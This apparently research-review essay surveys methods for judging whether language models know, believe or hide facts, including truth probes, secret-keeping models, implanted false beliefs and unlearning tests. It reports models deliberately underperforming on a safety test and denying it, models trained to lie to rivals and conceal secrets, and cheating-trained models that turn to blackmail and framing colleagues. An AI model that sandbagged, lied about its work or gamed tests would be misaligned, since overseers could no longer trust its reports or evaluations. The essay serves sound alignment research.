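Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran some tests when it didn't. Its developers would want to know whether this was a lie or an error, because an agent that loses track of its work needs different training from one that lies about it. That depends on whether the agent had a belief-like representation of the truth when it made the report. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that evaluating a lie detector requires examples that people can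 confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them.

A company that plans to publish a model's weights has to judge whether it has removed dangerous information or only made it harder to reach. The relevant sense of knowledge here is stored information, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model as well as question it.

If a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, its developers have to judge whether it lacks that ability. They need to know the most that anyone could get out of the model with a given amount of effort, and one poor score can't show that. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety test and then denied it. Investigators who can only send prompts and read replies may miss this. *AuditBench* (2026) cites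 an exercise in which prompts and replies alone weren't enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he counts 47 + 35 = 92 as true and 47 + 35 = 82 as false. In a task about cities, Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. The researchers trained eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 models.

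They then trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would be wrong about Bob's questions whenever the model answered incorrectly. Probes on the middle layers usually predicted the correct answer, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted the model's answer.

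In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one with full access to correct labels for Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best transferred probe scored 0.79, so it recovered

$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76$$

of the gap, or 75% before rounding. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54%, and only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the questions, including Bob's.

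This success is unsurprising for addition, because a model must work out the true sum to apply Bob's rule. But his rule for hemispheres doesn't require a city's latitude, and the same method recovered 92% of the gap there, compared with 81% for addition. The models seem to have represented the correct answer even when their own answers didn't depend on it.

This design measures whether a probe can read the truth from a model's activations. Using it to study lying assumes that a model is being untruthful when its answer contradicts the truth in its activations. That assumption is doubtful here because at least three of the tasks use questions of the form "Does Bob think that…", so an answer that is wrong about a city may correctly report what Bob thinks.

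In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which a model's reward depends on deceiving someone. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, a 9-billion-weight Gemma model gave the rival a false answer every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, as if the model had reversed its record of the truth.

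This is because the true number and the rewarded answer are always the same with an ally, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe has learned. With a rival they are always opposite, so a score of 0.006 as a detector of truth is also a score of 0.994 as a detector of the rewarded answer. When Jayabahu trained the probe on both kinds of conversation, using the true number as the label, it scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples. Probes trained only on allies did equally well in earlier layers, which fits what Mallen and colleagues found about middle and late layers.

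Developers who train a lie detector only on honest answers could make the same mistake. Fixing it requires reliably labeled examples of deception, which Smith and colleagues say are missing. The perfect score is also limited evidence, because the prompt stated the number and the probe may have only detected a copy of it, and none of the models deceived reliably in versions of the game where they had to infer the number.

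Even a probe that detects the truth wouldn't distinguish a lie from an error. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can often recover the correct result of a calculation when a model has made an ordinary mistake. The probes may be doing some of the arithmetic themselves, but a model could also compute the right answer and then fail to output it. Calling a false answer a lie requires evidence that the model used its representation of the truth in choosing that answer.

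### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appears in its training data. Another answers as though the user is a woman, or a man, but says it doesn't know the user's gender. A third follows an encoded instruction in the prompt. To confirm that the models used the hidden information, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on it, such as questions whose answers differ for men and women. The models did about as well as ordinary copies whose prompts stated the secret.

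A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The table shows how well each type of method worked when someone asked about the secret directly.

| Type of method | User's gender | Encoded instruction | Secret word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the model continue a text that someone else began | Over 90% | Over 90% | Largely ineffective |
| Reading the activations | Some improvement | Some improvement | Largely ineffective |
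| Adding noise or raising the temperature | Little improvement | Little improvement | Largely ineffective |

An auditor would guess the gender correctly half the time by chance. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the activations of the original models, which had no secrets. These readings didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

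Reading the activations worked less well on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, which leaves the information in the weights but not in the activations. It helped more on ordinary requests, which often require the model to use the secret. The secret word was hard to extract partly because training had suppressed the English word. Training apparently had not suppressed the idea, since the model occasionally gave the word in another language.

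These experiments measure how much an auditor can extract with particular tools, and they rest on the assumption that a model knows whatever its behaviour depends on. That may not hold for the model that treats every user as a woman. Its 500 main training examples might have taught it only to give advice that suits women, without any representation of who is asking. But it will name the user's gender under the right conditions, so the training probably did activate something more general than a habit of giving such advice.

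A model trained to hide information is a poor test if it reveals that information too easily. *AuditBench* therefore uses models with a wider range of hidden behaviours and varies how strongly their training discourages disclosure.

### False facts that a model comes to believe

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used 24 such claims in four groups: events after the model's training data ended, earlier events, subtle technical falsehoods, and obvious falsehoods such as an inverse cube law of gravity. For each claim, another model wrote tens of thousands of documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of them, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

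Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a model held each belief in three ways. They checked whether the belief affected the model's work on tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the belief, for instance by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against it. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the false fact the same way it represented true ones.

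Models trained on documents containing a false fact usually passed the tests of behaviour, except when the fact was among the most absurd. Stating the false fact in the prompt also affected what the model did, but the model often abandoned it under pressure. A method that edits particular weights did badly throughout. Longer reasoning had little effect on the implanted beliefs. A reasoning model implanted with a false baking temperature of 450°F acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

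An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for facts only stated in the prompt, which the models readily abandoned, so passing this test doesn't show much. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model. They trained probes to tell true from false on all subjects but one, then tested them on the remaining subject. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

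A probe that detects an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers' documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected that difference instead.

This design measures belief rather than knowledge, since the claims it tests are false. It assumes that a belief is a state that resembles the model's other beliefs in both behaviour and internal representation, but a state can meet one of these criteria without the other. Behaviour can also be inconsistent across tasks. The model with the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage containing it.

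Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, added a test of how an implanted belief affects later training. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests often start to misbehave in other ways, such as blackmailing someone or framing a colleague, apparently because pretraining has linked cheating with bad conduct. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable prevents this other misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same result by implanting the belief beforehand, with about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

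The model expressed the implanted belief when asked, applied it elsewhere and defended it in debate. Researchers then trained it on problems that rewarded cheating. On a misconduct score that averaged ten measures, the four training runs with the implanted belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs that started from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Although the belief seemed secure in conversation, it did not prevent misconduct after this training and may have increased it.

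A different set of documents, which described models that cheat as preferring to judge actions by their consequences, worked as intended. The original model didn't have this association, but after the model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave many more answers based on consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association but can't reliably override one from pretraining, which uses thousands of times as much text. They tested only one model, and "cheating is acceptable" is partly a value, so the result may not apply to plain facts such as a baking temperature. Still, the result shows that a model can pass the usual tests of belief while an older association shapes how later training changes it.

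### Whether unlearning removes anything

Unlearning is further training that aims to make a model lose particular information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success with mutual information. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if

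$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0 .$$

The final weights would then be no different, except by chance, if the organisation had been founded in the other year.

Nobody can measure this directly, so Deeb and Roger retrained the model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost and tested it on others. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. For each set, they applied unlearning to five groups of 157 facts, retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group rises, the information must have been in the weights all along. They compared the result with that of the original model after the same retraining:

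$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}} .$$

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three methods for removing knowledge from Llama 3 8B. One made the target text less probable, another disrupted the model's activations on the target subjects, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact, which means most of the information was still in the model but harder to reach.

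This design measures stored information that retraining can recover, and it assumes that undoing the suppression of some facts will undo it for the rest. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the facts were still present. They taught it the birth years of invented people by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%. However, retraining might still fail to recover the facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a separate part of the model. A high recovery rate is therefore good evidence that information remains, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it is gone.

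The results haven't changed much for standard methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models treated with two of them regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions after modest retraining. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had damaged them too badly to work properly. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that after a model was retrained on 400 ordinary instruction-following examples, none about the forgotten subject, attempts to get harmful answers from it succeeded about 40% of the time.

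*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) suggests why this happens. It compares a model's activations before and after unlearning and finds little change in the first two-thirds of the layers. Unlearning mainly altered the last stages, where the model turns its internal state into words. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that existing methods mostly change the dominant patterns in the activations, which retraining easily restores. Its own method targets minor patterns, and retraining reverses much less of the unlearning. This protection is useful, but it doesn't show that the facts were removed, because a method designed to resist retraining may just be better at hiding them from a retraining test.

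Retraining can also help to show whether a model failed a test on purpose. If it did, training it on correct answers to some questions may improve its answers to unrelated ones. This method works for separate facts but not for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems would help with others anyway.

### Does planted knowledge behave like the real thing?

All these experiments rely on brief extra training, which may not store or suppress information the way pretraining and commercial assistant training do. How much this matters depends on what the extra training supplied.

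| Experiment | Source of the knowledge | What brief training adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes for Bob | Mostly pretraining | The mistakes |
| Secret keeping | Brief training, or the prompt | The use of the secret and the denial |
| False facts | Brief training | The belief |
| Unlearning | Pretraining, except for the birth years | The suppression |

Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birth years and then tried to remove them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, compared with at least 88% for facts from pretraining. A model that had never learned the birth years reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods left almost nothing that the test could detect and would have seemed to work if they had been tested only on planted facts.

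*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) applied the same unlearning method, with the same settings, to real and invented faces and landmarks in two models that process both images and text. The models lost their knowledge of the invented ones, which they had learned in brief training, much faster than of the real ones.

Planted knowledge can also be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 specially trained models, including 20 with false facts and six with secret words. The researchers ran web text unrelated to the training through each model before and after it was trained, and compared the activations for the first few tokens. The differences pointed to words related to the subject of the training, such as "culinary" in a model that had learned false facts about baking. An AI agent with this information identified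 specific details of the training over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models.

A method that reads activations could therefore succeed on these models by detecting the traces of narrow training. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues found that reading the activations was unrealistically effective at finding the secret word, and they had to retrain the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related material. Mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the traces in the larger study too, but it sometimes made the model learn the intended material less well.

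So the objection applies to many existing test models, but better training can address part of it. When Slocum and colleagues mixed false facts with web text, a linear probe could not distinguish the most plausible ones from true facts. The suppression in these experiments may also be more realistic than it looks. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes recent evidence that training after pretraining generally adds shallow mechanisms that block certain responses in certain contexts. If commercial assistants work like this, training a model on a few hundred examples of denial may imitate their suppression reasonably well.

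*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so the researchers did not need to plant any knowledge. The models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally give correct ones, so they must have some of the facts. The researchers tested them on 90 questions generated by GPT-5.2, with over 1,500 true facts as answers. Across ten replies to each question, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights normally revealed 26% of the facts. After further training on general honesty, which included nothing about the censored subjects, it revealed 73%.

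Some findings from planted secrets carried over to the censored models. Having the models continue a suitable text brought out more facts, and this also worked on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. But having them write the user's side of the conversation, one of the best methods for planted secrets, made their answers less truthful than using no method, so an auditor who had ranked the methods on planted secrets would have chosen badly.

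Censored models also offer an unusually natural test of lie detection. The researchers showed a model its own reply, presented as another model's, and asked whether it was accurate. The model judged almost as well as an uncensored one. It could evidently recognise many of its own falsehoods, but this doesn't show that it represented them as false while writing them.

Tests that use natural knowledge lack a complete record of what the model knows. The list of facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, not from anything the researchers knew about Qwen's training. They can't tell whether Qwen was still suppressing the 27% of facts it never stated or had never learned them.
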